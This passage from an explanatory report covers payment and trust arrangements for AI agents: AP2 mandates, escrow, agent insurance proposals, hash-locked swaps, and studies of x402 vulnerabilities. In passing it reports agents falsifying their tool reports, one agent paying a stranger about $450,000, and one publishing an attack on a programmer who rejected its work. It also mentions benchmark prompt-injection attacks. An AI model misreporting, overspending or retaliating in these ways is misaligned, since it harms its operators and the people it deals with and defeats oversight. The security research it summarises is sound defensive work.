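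Card networks have not yet adapted their dispute rules to AI agents. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* notes that Mastercard's public chargeback guide of May 2026 has no category for an agent's mistakes, and Chargeflow found no separate dispute rules for agents in Visa's October rules. A cardholder who simply dislikes the agent's choice therefore has a reason to claim the goods were "not as agreed", and the merchant usually bears the loss.

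Cards also suit larger purchases than most agents make from one another. Birch cites Meta's report that purchases through its shopping agent, Muse, averaged over $200. The much smaller payments on x402 carry no right to a chargeback. FBT Gibbons notes that many stablecoin issuers can freeze or unwind payments, but usually only when a government or law enforcement body requests it.

### AP2 step by step

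Google's AP2 produces signed records, called mandates, that a bank or a court could use as evidence in a dispute. A Checkout Mandate covers the purchase and a Payment Mandate covers the money. Each can be open, meaning it sets limits, or closed, meaning it approves one particular purchase.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes what happens when the owner is not present. Suppose the owner will pay up to $12 for a dataset from any of three sellers:

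1. The buying agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate containing these limits.
2. The owner reads and signs both on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls, with no language model involved. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so that another agent cannot use them, and AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent finds a dataset for $10, and the seller sends a signed checkout with the item and price.
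4. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate. Both are tied to the hash of that checkout, so any later change to the item or price would show.
5. The service that holds the owner's payment details checks the closed Payment Mandate against the owner's limits. If it passes, the service releases a credential for the payment.
6. The seller checks the Checkout Mandate against its own checkout and the owner's limits. Its payment processor then checks that the credential fits this purchase and takes the payment.
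7. The seller and the processor return signed receipts.

If the owner is present, they approve the final checkout themselves, so open mandates are unnecessary. Otherwise, the agent may not present another open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the last one. This is meant to stop it from using one permission for several purchases. But the rule only works if the agent follows it, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the other parties would be wise to count purchases too.

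Together, the mandates and receipts show what the owner allowed, what the seller offered and what the agent approved, but not whether the dataset arrived or was any good. The seller's receipt records only whether the seller accepted the mandate. CryptoSlate's *Can crypto protect us against the growing web of economic AI agents?* makes the same criticism, that AP2 proves permission but not the outcome. A mandate also cannot show that the owner's limits captured what the owner wanted, so the agent in Goodwin's flight example could present a flawless set of mandates.

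Spending limits that cover several purchases are another difficulty. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes an owner who allows $300 a month for groceries. A fourth purchase can exceed the limit even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, has drafted a shared service where payment companies could register and look up owners' instructions.

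AP2 also leaves out how to settle disputes and what happens when one shopping agent delegates to another. It is therefore most useful to an owner who can already take the evidence to a bank or a court.

### Does escrow only move the trust?

Defenders of reputation and law also object that escrow only moves the buyer's trust from the seller to the evaluator, the code and whoever holds the funds. Even if a smart contract holds the payment, the company that issued the stablecoin may be able to freeze it. CryptoSlate argues that whoever controls evaluation controls the marketplace, and cites a developer's complaint that everyone verifies the payment but not the work.

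Even if escrow only moves trust, that can be a gain when the trust ends up somewhere smaller and easier to inspect. A buyer that deals with 1,000 sellers through one evaluator has one record to examine instead of 1,000, and anyone can read a public contract before putting money into it. The evaluator also expects many more cases than a seller that trades once, so Klein and Leffler's condition, that future business be worth more than the gain from cheating, may hold for the evaluator when it fails for the seller. Escrow would then reduce the need for reputation a great deal without removing it.

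How well the reply holds up depends on the work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) observe in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a buyer can delegate a task such as a mathematical proof without trusting the worker, because a program can check the result, whereas open-ended research requires either a trusted worker or expensive oversight. For a file with a known hash, the evaluator has almost no discretion, and the reply seems right. For a forecast or a market report, the evaluator has to judge quality much as the buyer would, so the buyer has to trust the evaluator's competence as well as its honesty.

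Chargebacks also depend on a trusted judge, the bank that decides whether the buyer gets its money back. But Regulation Z requires card issuers to investigate cardholders' complaints, and ERC-8183 places no such duty on evaluators. If an evaluator rejects good work, the provider's only recourse is to find out who owns the evaluator.

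## The case for adding insurers and screening to collateral

People who want to add insurers and screening, meaning checks on an agent before anyone relies on it, accept most of the case for escrow. But they point out that the fee is often the smallest thing the client has at risk. In the token exchange from ERC-8183's specification, escrow could return only the fee, even if the provider kept the client's capital. Similarly, if an agent needs a password to repair a database and then deletes the records, refunding the fee would do little to make up for the loss.

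Hua and colleagues call a job fee-only if the client risks only the fee, as when an agent writes a report or makes a slide deck. They call it fund-involving if the client must hand over money before anyone can check the result. The line is not always clear, since they treat tax filing as fee-only but note that a wrong return can bring penalties and audits, which a refunded fee would not cover. They model only losses of money. They think the approach would extend to data and access, but say the value of these depends heavily on the case.

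### The Agentic Risk Standard

The Agentic Risk Standard (ARS) is a proposal published in April 2026. The client and the seller first sign an agreement that fixes the task, the fee, the deadlines and the test for success. The job's fee track is ordinary escrow. Its funds track controls the money the seller needs to do the work, and an underwriter can insure it.

In the paper's example, a man called Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

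1. Andy's assistant, which is also an agent, offers a second agent 50 cents for the job. The second agent asks for $2.00, and both sign at that price.
2. The assistant locks the $2.00 fee in escrow.
3. The seller asks an underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter quotes a premium of $0.20 and demands $1 of collateral from the seller.
4. Andy signs for the premium himself, and the seller locks up the $1.
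5. The assistant approves the release of the $10. Either Andy or the underwriter must approve it too.
6. The seller changes the money through a bank and submits the receipt.
7. An evaluator checks the receipt against the agreement. If the job was done properly, the seller gets its $2.00 fee and its $1 back, and the underwriter keeps the $0.20.

If the money disappears instead, Andy gets the fee back and claims his $10 from the underwriter. The seller's $1 goes toward the claim, and the underwriter pays the other $9. Andy loses only the 20-cent premium. At that price, the underwriter breaks even if about one job in 45 fails. But it covers only the kinds of failure listed in the policy, up to the policy's limit. If the job fails in some other way, Andy bears the loss and the seller gets its collateral back.

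If Andy declines the premium or the seller refuses to post collateral, the job stops unless Andy signs a statement accepting the whole risk. The funds track therefore always needs a person's signature, either to buy cover or to go without it. This may be sensible for a large currency trade, but it would defeat the purpose of agents that make 32-cent purchases by themselves.

ARS is meant to work with the protocols agents already use. It can take AP2's signed mandates as evidence that the owner authorised the job, and use x402 to move the money. It adds rules for claims, which AP2 lacks. It does not specify how the underwriter should set a price.

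### Testing the underwriter in a simulation

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs involving funds. The median job involved about $55, a few were far larger, and the average chance of failure was 15%. The simulated underwriter asked for almost no collateral on the safest jobs and close to the full amount on the riskiest. The share of sellers willing to lock up collateral fell from 90% for a negligible sum to 10% for the full amount. When a seller refused, the client went ahead uninsured half the time. Clients estimated each seller's failure rate from 100 past jobs and bought insurance if their expected loss exceeded the premium.

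When the underwriter charged exactly its expected loss, clients bought cover on about 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%. The underwriter lost $1,412, even though it knew every seller's true chance of failure. By the model's formulas, such an underwriter breaks even on average, so the loss was partly bad luck, but the underwriter had no margin to absorb it. With a 10% markup, it made $3,419. When the underwriter doubled the premium, clients bought cover on only about 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. At every price, requiring collateral also stopped some risky jobs from going ahead, which reduced failures by 12% to 23%.

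The researchers then made the underwriter worse at spotting risk. When it missed every failure, it charged nothing for cover, clients insured 82% of jobs, and the underwriter lost $67,483. Client losses fell by as much as 91% in runs like this, but that overstates the protection because the model lets the underwriter keep paying claims after its money runs out, whereas a real one would have left its last claimants unpaid.

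The simulation isn't calibrated to any real market, and Hua and colleagues don't claim it is. They conclude that estimating risk is harder than moving the money. Several authors have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Two are from t54.ai, one of whom is its founder, according to Fortune (2026), and a third works at Virtuals, which has its own escrow protocol for agents.

### Paying claims from the seller's own deposit

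In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (October 2026), Hua (a different Hua, at Carnegie Mellon University), Tsuchiya and colleagues have the company that provides an agent pay claims from its own deposit, without an outside underwriter. They note that the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions, which may be far less than a customer has lost.

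The provider makes a promise that a program can check and backs it with a reserve held in a smart contract. For instance, the provider of an email assistant might promise that the assistant will write only to people on a list. The provider could offer 0.1 ether (Ethereum's currency) for each breach and deposit 1 ether, enough for ten claims.

While the agent works, software records each action and sends the user a signed hash of the record so far, so that the provider can't rewrite it without being detected. The record is needed because an agent may misreport what it did. The paper cites an investigation of one hacking incident, which found that agents had altered what their tools reported in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. A user who suspects a breach files a claim and posts a bond. The provider then has three days to hand over the record, and an independent verifier checks it for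 a breach. If there was one, the user gets the payout and the bond back; otherwise, the provider keeps the bond. A provider that withholds or changes the record loses the claim automatically.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers tested the checks on recorded runs from three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks:

| Test | Runs with a violation | Caught from existing records | Caught with better records |
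|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (attacks that plant instructions for the agent) | 427 | 93% | Not retested |
| τ³-bench (customer service) | 274 | 18% | 60% |
| ClawsBench (office work) | 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The overall figures overstate how well the system works, because most of the violations came from the benchmark where it did best. It did badly on customer service because users gave permission in ordinary conversation, which a program can't reliably check. Once the agents logged consent in a fixed format, it caught over three times as many violations there. It also raised false alarms on 6.7% of the runs without a violation, or 7.4% with better records. In one false alarm, a user had asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife, whose address was in his message but not on the approved list. Blockchain fees were less than a cent per session.

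The paper also examines nine real incidents. In one, a stranger asked an agent for about $320, and the agent sent tokens that its operator valued at about $450,000. A promised spending cap could have flagged the payment, provided the agent's software recorded the amount, but the operator would have received only the payout fixed in advance. In another, an agent published an article attacking a programmer who had rejected its work, and no rule of this kind could determine whether the article was defamatory.

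The paper calls this insurance, but it is a deposit with a schedule of payouts. There is no premium, nobody pools the risk, and no outsider judges whether the deposit is big enough. The researchers acknowledge that a provider that knows how to make its own agent break a promise could claim the reserve before its customers do. They reply that anyone could see the empty reserve, so the provider could do this only once and would lose its reputation. The deposit thus still depends on the provider caring about its reputation.

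In *Insured Agents*, Hu and Chen (2025) reintroduce a third party by having specialised insurer agents post the stake for working agents in return for premiums and the right to audit them.

### Matching the protection to the possible loss

A broader argument for mixing methods comes from Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*. They compare six reasons that one agent might have to rely on another:

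| Their name | What the other side relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Credentials signed by a third party | The issuer may be careless, or slow to withdraw them |
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | Nobody has checked it |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what the agent did | It is costly, and a harmful instruction carried out correctly still passes |
| Stake | Collateral the agent can lose | It fails if cheating pays more than the stake, or if the attacker doesn't mind losing it |
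| Reputation | Feedback from past customers | Agents can fake it or change their names, and newcomers have none |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | Tight limits make the agent less useful, and it may get around them |

They conclude that none of the six is enough, and that protection should rise with the harm an agent could do. An agent's own description of itself is enough if it only reads public information. For small, reversible payments, they want signed instructions and a small refundable bond. For serious transactions, they want proof of what the agent did, plus a stake or insurance scaled to the worst possible loss. At this level, reputation can help a client choose between candidates but cannot replace the proof. Where lives or critical systems are at risk, people must also approve the agent's actions, and the organisation behind it must carry insurance.

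Hu and Rong see a dilemma in deciding when an agent should lose its stake. If it loses the stake only for deliberate cheating, nobody pays for careless harm, but if it also loses the stake for accidents, honest agents may decline to take part. Insurance eases the dilemma because an insurer can compensate the client for an accident without anyone having to call it misconduct.

Hu and Rong based these conclusions on analysing designs, not running the systems, and at least one of the designs has done worse in practice than on paper. They suggested that agents could rely on ERC-8004's identity and reputation registries for low-stakes dealings, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) later found its reputation signals cheap to manipulate. Gong, who is outside this camp and thinks law and identity must remain, also treats payment, identity and checking as separate layers, and says that blockchain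 tools are not meant to make trust unnecessary.

### Why an insurer might be a good inspector

In their July 2026 report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argue that insurers have the right incentives to judge which agents are safe enough to handle a client's money. An auditor loses little if it approves a bad agent, whereas an insurer has to pay the claim. Trout and colleagues want insurers to test agents before covering them, repeat the tests as the agents change, and base each customer's price on the results and the customer's safeguards.

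Supporters' best precedent for adding insurers comes from medicine. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists pooled their claims records to find out what was going wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices got premium cuts of 15% to 25%. Anaesthesia deaths fell from one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other medical advances must have contributed, but the case shows insurers paying for safety because it saves them money.

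The report's lead organisation, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, insures AI agents. According to Fortune (2025), its approach centres on AIUC-1, its own standard of auditable safeguards. The company would gain if others accepted the report's argument, but the report acknowledges the obstacles and says that insurability "is trending the wrong way".

### Pricing without a claims history

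Underwriters normally set premiums from past claims, but Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, say that no histories of settled claims exist yet for AI agents. Even once claims accumulate, they may soon be out of date. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can finish alone is doubling about every four months, so last year's losses may be a poor guide to this year's agents.

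Insurers have priced new technology with little data before. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. A later study found this to be roughly right, and far better than a government estimate of once in 20,000 years. Trout and colleagues credit on-site inspections and specialist engineers for the insurers' accuracy. But a reactor design changes little over decades, while an agent may be running on a new model within months.

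Xu and colleagues propose pricing each job separately, based on the agent's log and how much the customer could lose, because an action that is harmless in a test system can be ruinous in a bank. On simulated data, a flat price per product missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per job, compared with $569 for their method. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 a job and subsidized some financial firms by up to $55,000. In a real market, the overcharged customers would leave, and the insurer would be left with the risky ones.

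The size of the improvement proves little, because the losses came from rules the researchers wrote, and their method had access to the same information. Experts accepted 295 of 300 sampled loss labels unchanged, so the rules are at least plausible. The paper also argues that an agent can be insured only if it has a defined role, meaning a fixed kind of task and limited permissions. A general-purpose agent doesn't produce comparable cases that an insurer could use to set a price.

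For now, insurers are mostly avoiding AI risk. Afroze, in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, reports that AIG and W.R. Berkley are moving to exclude AI liabilities from standard corporate policies. The older market for insurance against hacking also struggled with sparse data and changing threats, and Trout and colleagues report that insured businesses recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach.

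### When many agents fail together

Insurance works by pooling risks that are mostly independent. Suppose an underwriter covers 10,000 jobs like Andy's, each with an independent 1% chance of failing. It collects $2,000 in premiums and expects to pay about $900, and the real total will rarely be far off. If there is also a 1% chance that a faulty model update makes half the jobs fail at once, the underwriter could owe $45,000. Taking on more customers doesn't help, because the premiums and the possible loss grow in proportion.

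Xu and colleagues give the general result. Let q be the chance of a shared failure, S the average loss per job when one happens, and I the average loss otherwise. As the number of jobs grows, the variance of the average loss settles at

q(1 − q)(S − I)²

In the example, the standard deviation never drops below about 44 cents per job, more than twice the premium. If all failures were independent, it would fall to zero.

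The worry is realistic, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. They cite a 2025 case in which OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after many users found it sycophantic. The case shows how quickly one change can reach many users, though it did not involve a trading loss. However, most developers keep a backup model from another supplier, and each supplier has several models that fail in different ways.

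Insurers currently exclude large-scale failures at model suppliers and cap policies at tens of millions of dollars. These limits keep insurers solvent, but they remove cover when many agents fail at once. Clearinghouses face a similar problem when several members default together, and they make the surviving members share the loss. The ARS simulation does not model this problem because its jobs fail or succeed independently.

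### Who takes care once somebody else pays?

Insurance can also make people careless, which economists call moral hazard. If Andy is insured for the full $10, he has less reason to choose a careful seller. The seller has little reason to be careful either, because it stands to lose only its fee and $1 of collateral. If it steals the $10, it gives up that $3 and ends up $7 better off than if it had done the job. The underwriter could demand the full $10 as collateral, but under the simulation's assumptions, nine in ten sellers would then refuse.

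Insurers' standard defences include making the customer pay the first part of any loss, refusing claims from customers who dropped their safeguards, and watching how the agent behaves during the policy. Xu and colleagues stress that a premium only moves a loss from one party to another, while a check before a risky action can prevent it. They applied such checks to 1,000 real logs from coding agents, running one only when the expected saving was greater than its cost. The average of the worst 5% of losses fell by 72%, although the researchers again used their own rules to assign the dollar values.

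However, insurers don't always benefit from openness. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits, and they think only governments can fix that.

Underwriting is harder when new identities are easy to create. Careless sellers can come back under new names, and one party can act as both client and seller, then claim insurance for money it lost to itself. An underwriter therefore needs to know who owns the agents on both sides, even though escrow and collateral were supposed to let strangers trade without knowing that.

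## Can payment and delivery happen as one step?

Traders need escrow, deposits and insurance because one side of a trade moves before the other. For example, on 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, at the end of the German business day. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutsche marks and were waiting for dollars in New York, where it was still morning. Herstatt's correspondent bank there stopped paying out Herstatt's dollars, and the banks that had paid first faced heavy losses. This could happen without anyone cheating because the two halves of each trade happened hours apart, a danger bankers still call Herstatt risk.

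Securities markets dealt with the problem through delivery versus payment, in which a settlement system hands over a share or bond only if the cash moves too. For currencies, a group of large banks set up CLS, which began settling trades in 2002. Both banks in a trade pay into accounts at CLS, which moves either both currencies or neither. These systems work because one institution controls both halves of the trade. The banks therefore have to trust CLS instead of trusting each other with the full amount.

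### Swapping one token for another

When two tokens are on the same blockchain, one smart contract can do the job of CLS. When they are on different blockchains, no single contract can move both, but the traders can use a hash-locked swap, which Maurice Herlihy (2018) analysed in *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps*. Suppose agent A has $100 in stablecoins on one blockchain and agent B has $100 worth of a different token on another.

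1. A picks a secret number and computes its hash. It locks its stablecoins in a contract that will pay B if B presents the secret within 48 hours, and will otherwise return them to A.
2. B checks that contract, then locks its tokens on the second blockchain under the same hash, with a deadline of 24 hours.
3. A collects the tokens by presenting the secret, which makes the secret public.
4. B reads the secret and uses it to collect the stablecoins.

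If B never locks its tokens, A gets its stablecoins back after 48 hours. If A never presents the secret, each gets back what it locked. B needs a later deadline to collect than A does, because otherwise A could collect at the last moment and leave B no time to collect.

Herlihy showed that the method also works for longer chains of trades. In his example, Alice pays Bob in one cryptocurrency, Bob pays Carol in bitcoin, and Carol signs over the title to her Cadillac to Alice. Nobody who follows the rules ends up worse off, even if the others cheat, as long as the contracts work and everyone can act before their deadlines.

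"Worse off" here ignores price changes. Once B has locked its tokens, A has up to 24 hours to decide whether to finish. A can complete the swap and gain $5 if the tokens rise to $105, or let the deadline pass and take its stablecoins back if they fall to $95. B has no such choice. Traders normally pay for an option like this, but A gets it free. A common rule of thumb values it at about 0.4 times the token's typical price movement over the period, or about $1.60 on a $100 trade for a token that typically moves 4% in a day. The option is worth less with a shorter deadline, and close to nothing when both assets are stablecoins.

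### Why nobody can simply swap a service

Computer scientists call the general problem fair exchange. Each side should get what the other promised, or neither should get anything useful. *On the Impossibility of Fair Exchange without a Trusted Third Party* (1999), by Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner, argues that no protocol between two parties alone can guarantee this. Roughly, one side has to send the last message needed to complete the exchange, and by then it already has what it wanted, so it can stop without sending it.

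The proof connects fair exchange to consensus, the problem of getting several computers to agree when one of them may fail. Earlier work had shown that no fixed procedure can guarantee consensus if messages can take any length of time, because nobody can tell a computer that has failed from one that is slow. The fair exchange result therefore applies when there is no outside help, messages have no time limit, and the guarantee must always hold. A hash-locked swap doesn't contradict it, because the two blockchains act as the trusted third party and the contracts enforce deadlines.

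A blockchain can hold a token and return it, but it can't do this with a service. For example, a seller must use computing power to make a forecast, and refunding the buyer does not recover that computing power. The buyer also can't return the forecast after reading it.

Two agents that keep a running total with signed updates also face this problem, even if the buyer has locked up money to cover the total. This arrangement is called a payment channel, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A402* that it tracks only the balances. If the buyer signs the next update before it has the answer, the seller can collect the money without doing the work. If the seller works first, the buyer can keep the answer and refuse to sign.

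### An x402 payment, message by message

Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent. With x402, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent asks the seller's server for the forecast with an ordinary web request.
2. The server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price, the currency, the blockchain, the address to pay and a time limit.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for one cent and repeats the request with the authorisation attached. No money has moved yet.
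4. The server sends the authorisation to a facilitator, which checks the signature, the amount, the recipient and the time limit.
5. If the facilitator approves, the server produces the forecast.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
7. The blockchain records the payment, the facilitator reports this, and the server sends the forecast.

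The seller does the work at step 5, before it has been paid, and the buyer pays at step 6, before it has the forecast. So with x402 one side still has to go first, but the wait is much shorter.

A web server usually answers within a fraction of a second, but a blockchain takes longer to make a payment hard to reverse. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) simulated a blockchain that adds a block every two seconds, roughly as Base does. Waiting for three blocks took about 6 seconds, and twelve took about 25. They recommend at least three blocks for purchases under $1 and twelve for those over $10. Six seconds is a long wait for a one-cent forecast, so a seller has good reason to send it as soon as the facilitator approves the authorisation, which gives the buyer a few seconds of credit. Zhang and colleagues find that some services wait for a recorded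 payment, while others accept a signal from outside the blockchain.

### Service without payment

Three studies in 2026 tested what can go wrong in this gap. Li, Wang and Wang made over 25,000 requests, mostly on their own equipment. They also tested four public services on a trial network and checked three software kits that sellers use. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Swiss university EPFL and Zhejiang University in China, tested 15 facilitators that together handled 99% of the x402 payments observed. In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the count of x402 payments on Base, examined Coinbase's official software kits and tested live services.

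In the simulation by Li, Wang and Wang, a server that released its answer without waiting for the blockchain went unpaid in up to 5.18% of cases, even with an honest facilitator. That rate mostly reflects the researchers' assumption that the blockchain would reverse 5% of payments, and they saw no reversals on the trial network. The simulation does show that a seller has no remedy in x402 if a payment disappears after delivery. No payments failed this way when the facilitator was honest and the server waited, but all of them could fail when the facilitator was dishonest.

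Sellers are more likely to go unpaid because the payment was never valid. Wang and colleagues looked at about 120 million x402 transactions from late 2025 and found that 1.99% failed on Base and 0.018% on Solana, another blockchain. On Base, 56% of the failures involved an authorisation that the buyer had already used or cancelled, and another 39% involved too little money. About a million failures from used or cancelled authorisations came from 57 senders, which might be abuse or software that keeps retrying. Ling, Chen and colleagues found a failure rate of only about 0.02% in a separate search of payment records, so the true share is uncertain. A seller loses out from a failed payment only if it has already delivered, and payment records don't show whether it had.

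The live tests show what happens when a seller does deliver first:

| Test | Deliveries | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Public trial service, one payment used repeatedly (Li, Wang and Wang) | 248 | 1 |
| Coinbase's facilitator, 3 of 50 rounds (Ling, Chen and colleagues) | 2 in each | 1 in each |
| Thirdweb's AI service, buyer's spending limit too low (Ling, Chen and colleagues) | 50 | 4 |
| Thirdweb's AI service, more sales than it could bill at once (Ling, Chen and colleagues) | 50 | 5 |

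In all four cases, the blockchain accepted each authorisation only once and rejected charges above the buyer's limit, but by then the servers had sent the answers.

Thirdweb, a company that makes blockchain software, did worst because its AI service charges by use. Neither side knows the price until the model has finished writing, so the server checks that the buyer has some money, sends the answer as the model writes it, and bills afterwards. In the spending-limit test, buyers paid for only about 2% of what they received. The sum at stake was under five cents, though, and Ling, Chen and colleagues found only 39 offers that charge this way, or 0.8% of those in Coinbase's catalogue after removing duplicates.

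Charging by use has another problem that faster payment wouldn't solve. Many AI models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and this costs the seller money even though the buyer never sees it. Suppose the same visible answer can cost the seller anywhere from 1 cent to $1, depending on how much hidden reasoning the question triggers. A price of 1 cent leaves the seller to absorb up to 99 cents, and a price of $1 charges an ordinary buyer 100 times the cost. At 10 cents, the ordinary buyer pays ten times the cost, and the seller recovers a tenth of its cost on the worst questions. In general, if hidden text can be Θ times as long as the visible answer, then any price based only on the visible answer is wrong for one side by a factor of at least

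√(1 + Θ)

The seller could bill for the hidden text too, but then the buyer would have to trust the seller's count. Ling, Chen and colleagues estimate that buyers could inflate costs by 35 to 3,213 times across ten commercial models. Most of that range rests on published figures for hidden reasoning, which the researchers could not measure directly.

A buyer can also pay for one item and receive another. The authorisation in step 3 names the recipient and the amount but not the item. None of Coinbase's four official kits reliably checked that a payment was for the item requested, and in all 100 tests a payment for one item unlocked another at the same price. The seller still gets its money, but it might hand over something it meant to ration or restrict.

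### Payment without service

Buyers can also lose money. The authorisation works for whoever submits it first, and in one of Li, Wang and Wang's tests, somebody submitted it before the seller's facilitator. The payment went through, but the facilitator's own attempt then failed, so the server refused the request and the buyer received nothing for the hundredth of a cent they had paid. This can also happen without an attacker, if a facilitator stops waiting for a slow payment and reports that it failed, and the payment then goes through.

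x402 gives buyers no right to a chargeback, so a dishonest seller can also take the money at step 6 and never send the forecast. Li and colleagues, who designed A402, count this among x402's basic flaws because even a careful facilitator can't prevent it.

### Facilitators, reports and fixes

Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators against eight rules. Four concern whether a payment is genuine and has settled, and four concern costs or actions that an outsider could force on the facilitator. They found 49 violations, including at least one by every facilitator and at least one of every rule. Fourteen of the 15 failed to reject some payments that were worthless or could not settle, which matters because the facilitator pays the network fee even when a payment fails.

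The researchers linked these violations to 31 vulnerabilities. They confirmed two that gave free service, three that let an outsider run up the facilitator's fees, and one that could have let an outsider take money from the facilitator's own wallet. They classed the other 25 as high risk but did not carry out the attacks, because doing so could have harmed real businesses. The wallet flaw was in one of the busiest facilitators. Over 93% of sellers used only one facilitator, so a fault in a large one would affect many sellers at once.

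All three groups reported their findings privately. Li, Wang and Wang filed three reports with Coinbase, and Ling, Chen and colleagues informed the affected companies. Wang and colleagues contacted 14 of their 15 facilitators in January 2026, because the other had no channel for security reports. By 6 February, Coinbase and two smaller facilitators, PayAI and Mogami, had confirmed six vulnerabilities and fixed some of them.

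The proposed fixes overlap a good deal. The buyer's signature should cover the item as well as the price. The server should record each payment as used before it sends anything, and should refuse any request it can't bill for. It should also either hold the answer until the payment settles or have the buyer's money reserved before it starts work, which is a form of escrow that lasts only a few seconds.

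Ling, Chen and colleagues built some of these defences and added a method for long answers, in which the server collects payment in instalments and stops if one fails. This limited a seller's loss from an interruption to a tenth of a cent. None of 500 attacks succeeded. The defences added 28 milliseconds to a typical request and raised network fees by about 30%. Because the researchers chose the attacks themselves, the results are better evidence that the defences stop known problems with little added delay or expense than that they stop every problem.

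### A402 and what it cannot guarantee

A402 goes further and tries to make work, payment and delivery a single step. It depends on trusted hardware, meaning a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can also sign a report of which program is running inside it. The buyer first puts money into what Li and colleagues call an atomic service channel, which is a payment channel with rules about the work. For each purchase:

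1. A program acting for the buyer, which also runs in trusted hardware, sets aside the price and sends the request.
2. The seller's hardware does the work and encrypts the result with a secret key. It returns the encrypted result with a payment signature that lacks one piece, and the missing piece is the same key.
3. The buyer's program checks this signature and approves the payment on condition that the seller completes it.
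4. The seller reveals the key to the buyer's program, which decrypts the result and credits the payment.

If the buyer's program stops responding at step 4, the seller can complete the signature and collect the payment through the blockchain. Anyone who has both the incomplete and the completed signature can calculate the key, so the buyer's program can still decrypt the result. As in the hash-locked swap, the seller can't collect without revealing the key.

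In tests that used a fixed 0.2-second delay in place of a real service, a purchase took about 0.35 seconds, and the system handled up to 2,875 requests per second. Li and colleagues estimate that 100 purchases cost $95.02 with x402 and $3.35 with A402, based on Ethereum's main-network fees of about 94 cents per x402 payment. Facilitators on Base paid about a quarter of a cent per payment, so 100 payments there cost about 26 cents, which is the most A402 could save. A buyer also has to open and close a channel with each seller. By their figures, this takes more computation on the blockchain than two ordinary payments, so the saving starts with the third purchase from the same seller.

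Pagnia and Gärtner's result still applies, with the blockchain and the company that makes the chip together acting as the trusted third party. Li and colleagues assume that the hardware works as advertised and exclude attacks that read secrets from a chip's timing or power use, although researchers have broken such hardware. The seller must also run its whole service inside the protected area. If the service relies on outside data, the hardware can't verify that the data is true.

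A402 also leaves the seller at risk of doing unpaid work. If the buyer's program disappears after the seller has done the work but before approving the payment, the buyer gets no result and the seller gets no money. The seller loses little on a one-cent forecast but a lot on a week of computing.

"Correctly executed" means only that the agreed program ran. If the program is a language model, A402 can show that the seller used the promised model rather than a cheaper one. The forecast may still be wrong, and the hardware can't assess its quality, so someone else would have to.

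### How much is at stake

For now, most x402 payments are too small for any of these failures to cost much. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments on Base, averaging 32 cents. On Solana, they used a looser count and found 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million, or 18 cents each. They traced only $187,861 of the $44.1 million paid on Base to services they could name, although as much as $20.3 million might have been genuine. Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 offers on Base, which led to just 811 payment addresses. Of those, 624 had received a payment, and the median one had earned $3.96 in total.

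A buyer in this market can usually lose only the price of one purchase. Even if 5.18% of average-sized payments failed after delivery, sellers would lose less than two cents per sale on average. Cards would protect the buyer better, but at the standard Stripe rate given in *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), the fee on a 32-cent payment would be 31 cents.

Buyers can also reduce their risk by paying in small instalments. If the $10 dataset comes as 100 files at 10 cents each, a buyer can pay for one, check it and then buy the next. A seller that cheats on the first file gets 10 cents and misses out on the other $9.90. For goods that can be divided like this, instalments may be cheaper than trusted hardware. They help less when faults take a long time to show, or when an agent buys from thousands of new sellers and loses a little to each.

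Some losses can exceed the price of a sale. A seller that charges by visible output may spend far more on computing than it earns, and a thief who reached a facilitator's wallet could take everything in it. Instalments also don't work for something that is useful only when complete, such as a $10,000 custom model. The buyer has to either pay before testing the whole model or have someone test it before the money moves.

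## Who decides whether the work was done?

When a buyer puts $10,000 in escrow for a custom model, the buyer's protection depends on the condition for releasing the money. The contract cannot test the model, so it pays when the evaluator approves, even if the approval is wrong.

An evaluator can approve bad work, or it can fail to approve good work and leave the seller unpaid. It can easily avoid the first mistake by rejecting everything or the second by approving everything. It is hard to avoid both mistakes by the deadline, at a cost below the job's value.

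### Work that a program can check

Suppose the buyer wants a million numbers sorted. A program can confirm that each number is at least as large as the one before, and that none is missing or added. With a market report, a program can check the length and the list of sources but not whether the advice is good.

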